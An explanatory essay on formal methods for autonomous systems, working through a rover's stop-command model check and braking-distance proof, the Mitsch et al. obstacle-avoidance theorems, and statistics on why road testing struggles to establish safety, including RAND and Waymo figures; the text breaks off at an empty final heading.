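# Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems: The Case for Them and the Standard Objections

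## Formal methods and autonomous systems: the basic ideas

Formal methods are mathematically based techniques for specifying, developing and checking software and hardware. An autonomous system is one whose software makes decisions without human control, such as a driverless car, a drone, a robot inspecting a nuclear plant, or a software agent with no physical body. Many of these systems are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure or kill someone. Engineers commonly use testing and simulation to find faults in them, and since at least 2007 researchers have also been applying formal methods.

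People who apply formal methods to autonomous systems are often asked why they use them. The computer scientist Matt Luckcuck starts from this question in a position paper, *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Luckcuck answers with four general approaches and five "recipes" for verifying particular parts of a system, and notes that myths about the subject, some flattering and some hostile, have survived for decades. Readers need some basic vocabulary to judge this answer.

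### What a formal check consists of

A formal specification is a statement of required behaviour in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. Engineers usually write requirements in ordinary prose, but a requirement like "the vehicle shall stop promptly for pedestrians" leaves "promptly" open to interpretation. A property is a single precise, checkable claim about behaviour, such as "the rover never hits a stationary obstacle".

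The check runs on a model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. (Machine-learning engineers use the word in a different sense.) A common kind is the transition system, which consists of a set of states, the possible starting states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and labels that record which basic facts hold in each state. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) model a traffic light with two states, one action that switches between them, and one fact, g, meaning "the light is green".

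Two such lights at a junction have a combined model with four states. The two lights must never be green together, which is written □(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂), where □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". If nothing coordinates the lights, this property can fail in two steps. Both lights start red, light 1 turns green, and then light 2 turns green while light 1 is still green.

The dominant notation in the field is temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs over time. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024. Of these, 117 described the system by states and transitions, 90 stated properties in temporal logic, and another 21 used a probabilistic version of it.

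An assumption is a condition about the world or the equipment that a proof takes as given. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a robot that moves among six regions. It must keep returning to region C₅, and it must go to region C₀ at some point after every PARK signal. Both duties rest on an assumption, that the signal is off infinitely often:

□◇¬park ⟹ (□◇(robot in C₅) ∧ □(park ⟹ ◇(robot in C₀)))

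Here ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and ⟹ means "implies". Suppose the signal jams on permanently. The left side of the formula is then false, so the whole formula is true and the robot meets its specification whatever it does, even if it does nothing. The proof would still be valid, but it would guarantee nothing about what the robot in the corridor does.

This is one reason to distinguish verification from validation. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, while validation is checking that the specification describes what people need. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the two as the questions "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" Formal methods mostly address verification, though writing a formal specification often reveals validation problems.

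Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found an example of such a problem in Singapore's official driving handbooks. One handbook suggests a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. A driverless car behind a badly parked vehicle in a narrow lane cannot pass without breaking one of these rules. People have to decide which rule should give way, because a proof cannot settle that.

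### Safety and liveness

The car in the narrow lane can obey both rules only by staying there forever. Ruling that out takes a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, whereas a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. Leslie Lamport described both kinds of property in 1977. For a driverless car in a competition, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give the safety property that the car's footprint never overlaps the space occupied by other vehicles and obstacles, □(footprint ∩ obstacles = ∅). They also give the liveness property that the car eventually visits its checkpoint, ◇(position = checkpoint).

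In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction precise. They treated an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences.

- P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can put matters right.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, however unpromising, has some continuation that satisfies P.

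They also proved that every property expressible in this way is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

A collision happens at an identifiable moment, so a recording of the drive can prove that the car broke its safety property, but no recording can prove that the car has failed to "eventually" reach the checkpoint, because it might still get there later. An engineer who wants that failure to show up in the logs has to add a deadline. "Reach the checkpoint within ten minutes" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, since there is a moment at which the car has missed the deadline. Safety and liveness also need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that excludes the bad event. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink for ever,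 such as the number of road segments left to drive.

The technical sense of "safety" is wider than the everyday one. For example, serving requests in the order they arrive is a safety property, even when nobody could get hurt.

### Four approaches

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model for a violation of a property. The engineer supplies the model and the property, and the tool returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, a step-by-step trace like the two moves that turned both traffic lights green. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), who won the Turing Award for inventing the method, observe in their award lecture, *Model Checking*, that some people use it only for the counterexamples. Its characteristic weakness is state explosion. A system of n components with m states each may have mⁿ states, and a counter of n bits has 2ⁿ. For one widely used temporal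 logic, the search time grows only in proportion to the number of states and transitions, so the difficulty is the size of the model rather than the algorithm. Engineers respond by leaving out details they judge unimportant.

Theorem proving means deriving a property by logical steps that a computer checks. The inputs are a description of the system and the property, both written as logical formulas, and usually some guidance from a person. The output is a proof. Because the argument is general, it can cover infinitely many states, which is useful for anything whose position and speed vary continuously. Luckcuck cites a proof of three safety properties for the grasping algorithm of a robotic arm mounted on a satellite that collects orbital debris. The method is harder to learn than the others, and its results are hard to explain to people without a mathematical background. A failed attempt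 is also less informative than a counterexample, since the property may be false or the proof may merely be difficult. Clarke and colleagues, who invented the competing method, think this poor support for finding bugs slowed the adoption of proof-based methods.

Runtime verification checks a stream of events from a running system, or its logs, against a formal specification and produces a verdict, which can trigger an alert or an intervention. In one driverless-vehicle project that Luckcuck describes, researchers used a model checker at design time to show that the vehicle always keeps a safe distance. On the road, a monitor compares the vehicle's surroundings with the design-time model. If they stop matching, for instance because another vehicle is already too close, the vehicle goes into a safe stop. Monitoring uses memory and processor time. It also covers only the run in progress, so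 it may detect a violation too late to do much about it.

Formal synthesis automatically generates a controller or plan from a formal specification. The engineer supplies the specification and a model of what the system can do and how its surroundings may respond. The tool returns a strategy that satisfies the specification in every execution of the model, or evidence that no such strategy exists. Given Singapore's two rules and a checkpoint beyond an immovable parked car in a narrow lane, the tool should report that no strategy exists. Synthesis also suffers from state explosion, which some robot planners avoid by planning only a short distance ahead. Mistakes in the specification are another problem, because the generated controller may violate any requirement the engineer left out.

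Researchers have used model checking far more than the other approaches. Of the 181 papers in the survey by Azaiez and colleagues, 130 used model checking, 24 runtime verification, 18 theorem proving, 17 synthesis of plans and 15 synthesis of controllers. (Some papers used more than one approach.) The search terms included model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving by name, which Azaiez and colleagues warn may have inflated the figures for all three. But that wouldn't explain why model checking is so far ahead of the other two.

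A team can use any of the four approaches with more or less ambition. It can do as little as write a formal specification. NASA's requirements tool FRET makes this easier by accepting a restricted form of English, which it can translate into temporal logic. A slightly more ambitious team might write down what each task in a robot's mission needs before it starts and what it guarantees when it finishes, then check whether any task needs something the previous one doesn't guarantee. Model checking a whole design is more ambitious, and using tools that search the program code itself is more ambitious still. The most ambitious option is a machine-checked proof that the code fully meets its specification. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, achieved this for their C program.

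Researchers pay little attention to the light end, and only six of the 181 papers stopped at specification. Practice in industry seems to differ. Luckcuck reports that formalising requirements was the most common formal technique in a survey of industrial projects. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues consider thinking formally about a design often more useful than the guarantee, because it exposes conflicting requirements while they are still easy to fix.

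### Autonomy, learning and the reality gap

Autonomy comes in degrees. A semi-autonomous robot plans and carries out a task with a human operator, while a fully autonomous one performs the task alone and adapts to conditions as it goes. How the software makes its decisions matters more for verification than its degree of autonomy.

In a typical driverless car, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe it, one subsystem turns data from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a picture of the surroundings. Another uses that picture to choose a route, decide on manoeuvres, compute a path and operate the steering and brakes. Engineers can write the decisions about manoeuvres as explicit rules, such as "if the light is red, stop at the line". Researchers call this approach symbolic AI. Because the rules are close to statements in logic, a person can inspect them and a tool can check them. Nobody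 knows how to write rules for recognising a pedestrian, so engineers use a learned component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Learned components, also called sub-symbolic, are much harder to inspect. Luckcuck expects many systems to need both, with rules for planning and learning for vision.

Formal work on learned components is recent, and there is still little of it. Azaiez and colleagues found 31 papers that applied formal methods to at least one learned component. The yearly count rose from 2018 and reached six in 2024, the highest for any year they covered.

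Even a system built entirely from rules has to act in a world that its designers described only in part. The reality gap is the difference between the model used at design time and the world in which the system operates. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, attribute it to sensors that have blind spots and interfere with one another, motors that wear, and other objects that move in ways nobody predicted. Some of the studies they reviewed left out the robot's environment. Others assumed that it was static and known in advance, an assumption that fails if the robot's job is to map an unknown building.

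### A modest thesis and a strong one

Advocates of formal methods differ in how much they claim. The strong thesis is that formal methods guarantee safety. *Why Engineers Should Consider Formal Methods* (Holloway, 1997) noted that some people had been promoting them for more than twenty-five years as the best available means to safe and reliable digital systems. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues still state the strong thesis when they write that formal methods limit the uncertainty arising from unknown physical environments and so "assure that [autonomous systems] will not misbehave". But they soon add that provable guarantees concern the model and not the actual system, which withdraws most of the claim.

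The modest thesis, which Luckcuck holds, is that formal methods are useful alongside testing, simulation and physical trials. Luckcuck calls them "by no means, a panacea" and recommends using them on the components that suit them, especially those that are also the most critical to safety.

The modest thesis is the one under test here, and it could still be false. Perhaps the parts of a robot that can be formally verified are seldom the parts that hurt people, or perhaps spending the same money on more testing would find more faults. If either were generally true, engineers would have little reason to use formal methods, however sound the mathematics.

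## Two checks worked through: a rover that must stop in time

To judge the modest thesis, readers need some idea of what a formal check involves and what an engineer gets out of it. Take a rover that drives along a corridor and must stop for obstacles. A model checker can determine whether its software applies the brakes within a set number of steps, because that question involves only a few discrete states. Whether the rover then stops before it hits anything depends on speeds and distances that vary continuously, so that check calls for theorem proving.

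### Model checking the stop command

The rover's software runs in 50-millisecond steps. At each step, the obstacle sensor writes "obstacle" or "clear" into a buffer that holds a single value, and the controller reads the buffer and decides whether to drive or stop. Both act at the same instant, so the controller always reads the value the sensor wrote one step earlier.

Three two-valued variables describe the situation: whether there is an obstacle ahead, what the buffer holds, and whether the rover is driving or stopped. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. ("Stopped" here means that the brakes are on. The model has no notion of how long the wheels take to come to rest.) The moves between states follow simple rules:

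- The buffer takes on whatever was ahead of the rover in the previous state.
- The rover stops if the buffer held "obstacle" in the previous state, and drives if it held "clear".
- The path ahead may become blocked or clear at any step.

The model deliberately leaves the path ahead unrestricted. Nobody can predict when an obstacle will appear, so the model checker has to try both possibilities at every step. Each state therefore has two successors, which makes 16 transitions in all.

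The engineer wants the rover to be stopped one step after an obstacle appears. In temporal logic this is

□(obstacle ⟹ ○ stopped)

The new symbol, ○, means "in the next step". The whole formula means that at every step of every execution, if there is an obstacle, the rover is stopped one step later. Without the □ ("always") at the front, the formula would apply only at the starting state.

The property is false. Starting from a clear path, a "clear" buffer and a moving rover, a model checker would return this counterexample:

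| Step | Path ahead | Buffer | Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | clear | clear | driving |
| 1 | obstacle | clear | driving |
| 2 | obstacle | obstacle | driving |

The obstacle appears at step 1. Between steps 1 and 2, the sensor writes "obstacle", but the controller has just read the old value, "clear", and keeps driving. The brakes don't come on until step 3.

A stale reading can also set a stopped rover moving. Suppose one person crosses the corridor, the path is clear for a single step, and then a second person follows. The rover has stopped for the first person, but when the second appears, the buffer still holds "clear" from the step in between, so the rover sets off towards the second person. A tester who puts a box in front of the rover and leaves it there will never see this. The model checker finds it because it visits every state, including the one with an obstacle ahead, "clear"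 in the buffer and the rover at rest.

The engineer could now change the software so that the controller reads the sensor directly. Or the requirement may have been stricter than necessary, and two steps would do:

□(obstacle ⟹ ○○ stopped)

This property holds. Four of the eight states have an obstacle ahead. From each of them, whatever happens in the corridor, the buffer holds "obstacle" one step later and the rover is stopped the step after that. All 16 two-step paths out of those four states therefore end with the brakes on. Whenever an obstacle is ahead in an execution of any length, the next two steps follow one of these paths, so checking the 16 paths proves the property for every execution.

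Real checks can be nearly as abstract. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System, a framework in which separate programs send each other messages through buffers of limited size. Luckcuck describes a project whose model included only how often each program sends messages and how large each buffer is. A model checker verified that no buffer ever overflows.

### State explosion

A person can check eight states by hand, but each added two-valued variable doubles the number. If the engineer adds the rover's speed and its distance from the obstacle, each stored in 8 bits, the model grows from 3 variables to 19 and from 8 states to 524,288. A model with 30 variables has 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. A tool that examined a million states a second would need 18 minutes for those, nearly 13 days for 40 variables, and more than 36,000 years for 60. Model checkers can handle large sets of states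 together, which lets them check larger models, but the number of states still limits them.

The eight-state model is better for omitting the rover's speed, because speed doesn't affect whether the stop command arrives within two steps. But whether the rover hits the obstacle does depend on its speed, which is a real number with infinitely many possible values. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, a common way to handle this is to build a finite model that stands in for the physical system and check the model. The alternative is to reason about the real numbers directly, using algebra and calculus.

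### How much room the rover needs

This calculation takes the reaction time e from the model checker's answer of two 50 ms steps, or 0.1 s. It also uses the rover's speed v at the moment of the sensor reading, its maximum acceleration A, and the minimum deceleration b that its brakes deliver.

In the worst case the rover is accelerating as hard as it can when the sensor detects the obstacle, and it goes on doing so until the brakes come on. During the reaction time it covers v·e + A·e²/2, and its speed rises to v + A·e. Braking to a halt from a speed u takes a distance of u²/(2b), so from the new speed it takes (v + A·e)²/(2b). Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the gap that the rover needs:

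v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(A·e²/2 + e·v)

The first term is the stopping distance of a rover that brakes at once. The rest is the price of reacting late.

Suppose the rover is moving at 2 m/s, can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 0.205 m and reaches 2.1 m/s before the brakes come on, then travels another 1.1025 m while braking, for a total of about 1.31 m. The guarantee no longer holds if the brakes deliver less than 2 m/s².

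Carrying the 0.1 s over from one model to the other can cause an error, because in the eight-state model an obstacle appears exactly at a step. The rover needs 1.31 m at the moment of a reading, but in a real corridor it may come within that distance of a wall just after the sensor has taken one, and then up to 50 ms pass before the next. An engineer who wants a fixed distance at which the sensor should report "obstacle" therefore has to use e = 0.15 s, which gives 1.47 m.

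### Why the proof covers every speed

Driving the rover at 2 m/s towards a wall tests one combination of speed, acceleration, braking and reaction time. If the rover stops in time, the engineer knows that this combination works.

Suppose the engineer forgot that the rover might be accelerating and calculated the gap as v·e + v²/(2b), which is 1.2 m at 2 m/s. Every test at a steady 2 m/s would succeed, because a rover that is not accelerating stops within 1.2 m. The mistake would show only when the sensor detected an obstacle while the rover was speeding up, and the rover would then hit it at about 0.66 m/s.

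A proof has to deal with that case, because it goes through everything that the controller is allowed to do. The condition that every step preserves, called an invariant, is here:

gap > v²/(2b)

In words, the rover always has more room than it would need if it braked immediately. This is true at the start if the rover is at rest and not touching anything. It also rules out a collision, because v²/(2b) is never negative, so the gap is always greater than zero. We still have to show that each permitted action preserves this condition.

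- **Braking.** The gap shrinks at the rate v. While the speed falls at the rate b, the stopping distance v²/(2b) also shrinks at the rate v, so the rover keeps whatever margin it had.
- **Standing still.** Nothing changes.
- **Accelerating.** The controller permits this only when the gap is larger than the full formula above. Before its next decision the rover uses up at most v·e + A·e²/2 of the gap, and what is left is still more than (v + A·e)²/(2b), its stopping distance at the new speed.

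Because these steps use no particular numbers, they hold for every speed, acceleration, positive braking power and reaction time, and so cover infinitely many test drives. With the engineer's mistaken formula, the argument for accelerating fails. At 2 m/s the rover would have 0.995 m left after the reaction time but would need 1.1025 m to stop, and the algebra shows a shortfall whenever A is above zero and the rover is moving.

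### The proofs for ground robots

The argument above is a one-dimensional version of a theorem about real navigation software. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University published *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* in 2013, and Luckcuck cites it as an example of theorem proving. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extends that work and contains the formula for stationary obstacles.

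They studied the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known method of steering. At each decision, the robot considers the combinations of forward and turning speed that it could reach within a short time. It discards any that would leave it unable to stop before the nearest obstacle, then picks the one that best serves its goal from the rest. The proofs show that every combination that passes the safety check is safe, so the result holds however the robot chooses among them.

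A robot of this kind is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. Mitsch and colleagues described it in differential dynamic logic, a language that puts program steps and differential equations side by side. A simplified theorem for the corridor rover would look like this:

gap > v²/(2b) ⟹ [(decide; move)∗] gap > 0

The semicolon means "and then", and the ∗ means "repeated any number of times". "Decide" stands for the choice between braking, standing still and accelerating. "Move" stands for the equations of motion, running for at most e seconds. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". So the theorem means that if the rover starts with room to stop, it never touches the obstacle, however often it decides and moves.

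Real robots also turn. The two-dimensional proof shows that the straight-line gap is enough on curves too, because a turning robot stays within a square around its starting point whose size depends on how far it has driven. The prover therefore does not have to solve the equations for every possible curve.

With moving obstacles, it is less clear what "safe" should mean, since no robot can prevent somebody from running into it. Mitsch and colleagues proved four different properties. The last column of the table shows the results of their formulas for the rover's numbers, assuming obstacles move at up to 1.5 m/s, react within 0.5 s and brake at 1.5 m/s² or more.

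| Property | What it guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles | Gap for the rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | The robot never hits an obstacle | They never move | 1.31 m |
| Passive safety | No collision happens while the robot is moving | A known top speed | 3.03 m |
| Passive friendly safety | The robot also leaves obstacles enough room to stop | A known top speed, reaction time and braking power | 4.53 m |
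| Passive orientation safety | While moving, the robot avoids obstacles that it could see when it chose its path, and it can stop within the area that it could see | A known top speed; those outside its view are responsible for avoiding it | 3.03 m from each visible obstacle |

The 2013 paper proved less than Luckcuck's summary suggests, which is that it verifies that a rover will not collide with stationary or moving obstacles. Passive safety allows a robot to stop directly in front of an oncoming vehicle that cannot brake in time, and the resulting crash does not violate the property. Passive friendly safety rules this out, but it still allows a collision if the other vehicle has room to stop and doesn't.

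All the safety theorems share some further assumptions. The controller must run at least once every e seconds, the brakes must deliver at least b, and the robot must drive forwards along arcs, as an ideal rigid body would. Its sensors must also detect the obstacles it is responsible for. Mitsch and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions by proving passive safety for robots that know their position or speed only to within a fixed error, and for robots whose acceleration and braking fall short of what the controller commands by up to a known factor. If the rover's position estimate can be off by 0.1 m, the gap must grow by the same amount, from 3.03 m to 3.13 m.

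### What the guarantee costs in movement

The proven limits are conservative. To keep the arithmetic manageable, Mitsch and colleagues measured distance along the two axes separately, which can require a gap up to 1.41 times as large as necessary when an obstacle lies diagonally ahead. They also calculated how fast various robots could pass through a doorway with 0.25 m of clearance. A robot that accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 s may go through at 0.63 m/s if nothing else moves, but its permitted speed drops to zero if obstacles might move at 2 m/s.

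The theorem prover checked the formulas but not the sample values printed beside them. In the 2016 version, a table of minimum distances for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones. For a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.05 s, the table gives 0.61 m, but the proved formula gives 1.70 m.

A robot that never moves would satisfy all four safety properties, so the 2016 version adds liveness proofs. One shows that a robot on a straight, empty lane can reach a waypoint and stop there. Another shows that a robot can get across an intersection while another vehicle crosses its path. This proof assumes that the other vehicle never stops, because a vehicle parked in the intersection could block the way forever. Both theorems establish only that some sequence of permitted decisions succeeds, so a robot that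 kept delaying could still fail to arrive. Further theorems address this by adding deadlines.

None of these proofs is about program code. Mitsch and colleagues note that another group had already used the theorem prover Isabelle to show that a C program correctly implements the dynamic window algorithm, but had argued informally, on paper, about how the robot would move. The two pieces of work complement each other. For unverified controllers, the 2016 version derives a runtime monitor from the model to check whether each decision meets the theorem's conditions. If the corridor rover were moving at 2 m/s with a gap of 1.25 m and its controller ordered it to accelerate, the monitor would reject the order, because accelerating requires a gap of 1.31 m. The rover could still brake safely, since stopping at once takes only 1 m.

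### How much of the proof was automatic

Mitsch and colleagues did the proofs in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. For the final version of *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) moved to a newer prover, KeYmaera X, and also checked the results in KeYmaera. Agreement between the two provers makes it less likely that a fault in one of them led it to accept a false theorem.

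Luckcuck reports that the prover performed 85% of the proof steps automatically, and the 2013 paper confirms this. The figure doesn't measure hours of work. Most of the remaining steps were simple rearrangements of formulas that the tool could not yet do by itself. But the researchers also supplied the invariants by hand, for both the repeated decisions and the continuous motion, and they describe this contribution as crucial. In the corridor example, the equivalent step is coming up with gap > v²/(2b), and the rest is routine algebra. The 2016 version repeats the 85% figure in the same words but has fifteen numbered theorems, compared with two in 2013, so the figure may describe only the earlier proofs.

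## The argument for formal methods and the limits of testing

The proof for the corridor rover covered every speed at once, while a test drive covers one. That advantage matters only if test drives leave too much doubt, so the case for formal methods rests partly on a claim about testing. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Failures of autonomous systems can kill people.
2. Testing alone cannot give the confidence that such systems need.
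3. Formal analysis covers every case of a model.
4. Engineers can model some safety-relevant parts of these systems faithfully and at acceptable cost.

Therefore formal methods belong in the toolkit.

If premise 1 or 2 is false, tests are enough. If premise 3 or 4 is false, engineers may need something more than tests, but formal methods won't provide it. Premise 3 is true more or less by definition, although the model may not match the machine. Whether premise 4 is true depends on the component and the budget. Statistics and accident records help in assessing premises 1 and 2, which concern the need for formal methods.

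### How much is at stake

Premise 1 is easy to support for vehicles. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. That week, in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Smith (2018) quoted an estimate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

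The premise doesn't hold for every autonomous system, since some, such as software agents that book meetings, are unlikely to cause deaths. For those that can, Luckcuck lists the people at risk as industrial workers, users of cars and domestic robots, and bystanders.

A driverless car that can kill people could still save lives overall if it killed less often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, count 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013. This affects premise 2, because how much confidence we need in a system depends on what it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. Aircraft, at the other extreme, must have fewer than one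 catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an engineer drives the rover at a wall 300 times and it stops every time. A rover that failed on 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, but the tests don't support any lower figure.

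In general, if a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The trials also have to resemble the conditions of real use, because three hundred runs on a dry floor are poor evidence of how a system will behave on a wet one.

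For software that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of trials. To support the aircraft requirement of one failure per billion hours, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at the required failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

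Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA with a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would fail about once in ten billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. That is no longer true of driverless cars, but 4,500 cars driving day and night would still need 76 years to accumulate three billion hours.

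Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that show up most often are found and fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

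Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. How much this helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. If they do, and three versions each fail on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Later work suggested that this was partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

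### Confidence from outside the tests

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The same holds for any length of time. So an observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without a failure must first see a billion hours without one, or start with a strong belief that the program is reliable.

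The two 1993 papers give only limited support to advocates of formal methods who would argue that a proof could justify such beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs can contain errors and that the model differs from the real product. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed.

Butler and Finelli point out that testing cannot establish that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, even if somebody has formally verified the program. No experiment could therefore show that formal verification works better than voting programs at this level of reliability. They conclude that the choice between the two must rest on extrapolation or on "nonexperimental reasoning". Premise 2 shows that tests leave a gap, but premises 3 and 4 have to show that formal methods help to fill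 it.

Premise 2 does not hold for all software either. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program makes one decision a day and a tester can check each decision in a tenth of a second, testing to their target takes only 1.32 years. They are pessimistic about systems that make many decisions a second, such as flight controls. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Driverless cars make decisions many times a second, but people want them to meet the standard of a human driver, who is much less reliable than a flight computer.

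### Where the 275 million miles come from

Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of getting through one mile without a death was R = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For a confidence level C of 95%, the number of miles without a death that a fleet needs is

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R) = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

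The 3/n rule gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is 275 million. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died during that driving, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

A perfect record is also the cheapest case. Kalra and Paddock worked out two harder ones, both at 95% confidence:

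| What the fleet counts | Miles with no failures, to match human drivers | Miles to estimate a human-level rate to within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% below the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

(The last column also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.)

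They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, such as simulation, scenario tests, pilot studies, and mathematical modelling and analysis. They didn't single out formal methods, and they expected some uncertainty to remain whatever developers did.

The table also contains a good reply to that conclusion. Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure their rates much sooner. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop 2016) made this point within days of the report's publication. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags, so if they crash less, they should also kill fewer people. By Bishop's reading of RAND's graph, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough to show that their crash rate was no worse than human drivers'. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer crashes assumes that driverless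 cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as people do. If they make new kinds of mistake, they could crash less often but more severely.

### Waymo's record

The best evidence against premise 2 comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected for human drivers. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

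This is far more than the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required for injuries, and the difference is much larger than the 20% they assumed. Chance cannot plausibly explain it. The comparison might be biased, since Waymo compiled it, but the company publishes the underlying data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. One adjustment in Waymo's favour accounts for the 32% of human injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without it the reduction would still be about 74%, and the comparison for severe crashes doesn't use it.

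An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller effect in the same direction. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, although their crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because they cover different kinds of crashes and different periods.

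So premise 2 is false if we need confidence that a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where it already operates, because experience on the road has shown this. The evidence on deaths is weaker, even though 271 million miles is nearly the 275 million in RAND's calculation. At the average death rate for human drivers, we would expect about three deaths over that distance, with a 5% chance of none. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

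### Bugs in a simulator

Another reply is simulation, since a developer can run thousands of virtual cars at once without endangering anybody. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who found that a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs that occurred during a robot's field test. This goes against the common worry that virtual worlds are too crude to expose real faults.

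That is an impressive result for a cheap tool, and it should make people slower to dismiss simulation. But the field test had already revealed the 33 bugs, so the researchers knew what to look for. Discovering an unknown bug is harder, because somebody has to simulate the right situation first. The sample is also small. Even if the 33 were a random selection of the robot's bugs, the result would be compatible with the simulator missing as many as one in seven.

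Waymo has used simulation to study events too rare to meet on the road. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the original crashes were fatal, the result is relevant to the missing evidence on deaths, but it doesn't cover crashes that a human driver would never have caused.

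### What a good record leaves open

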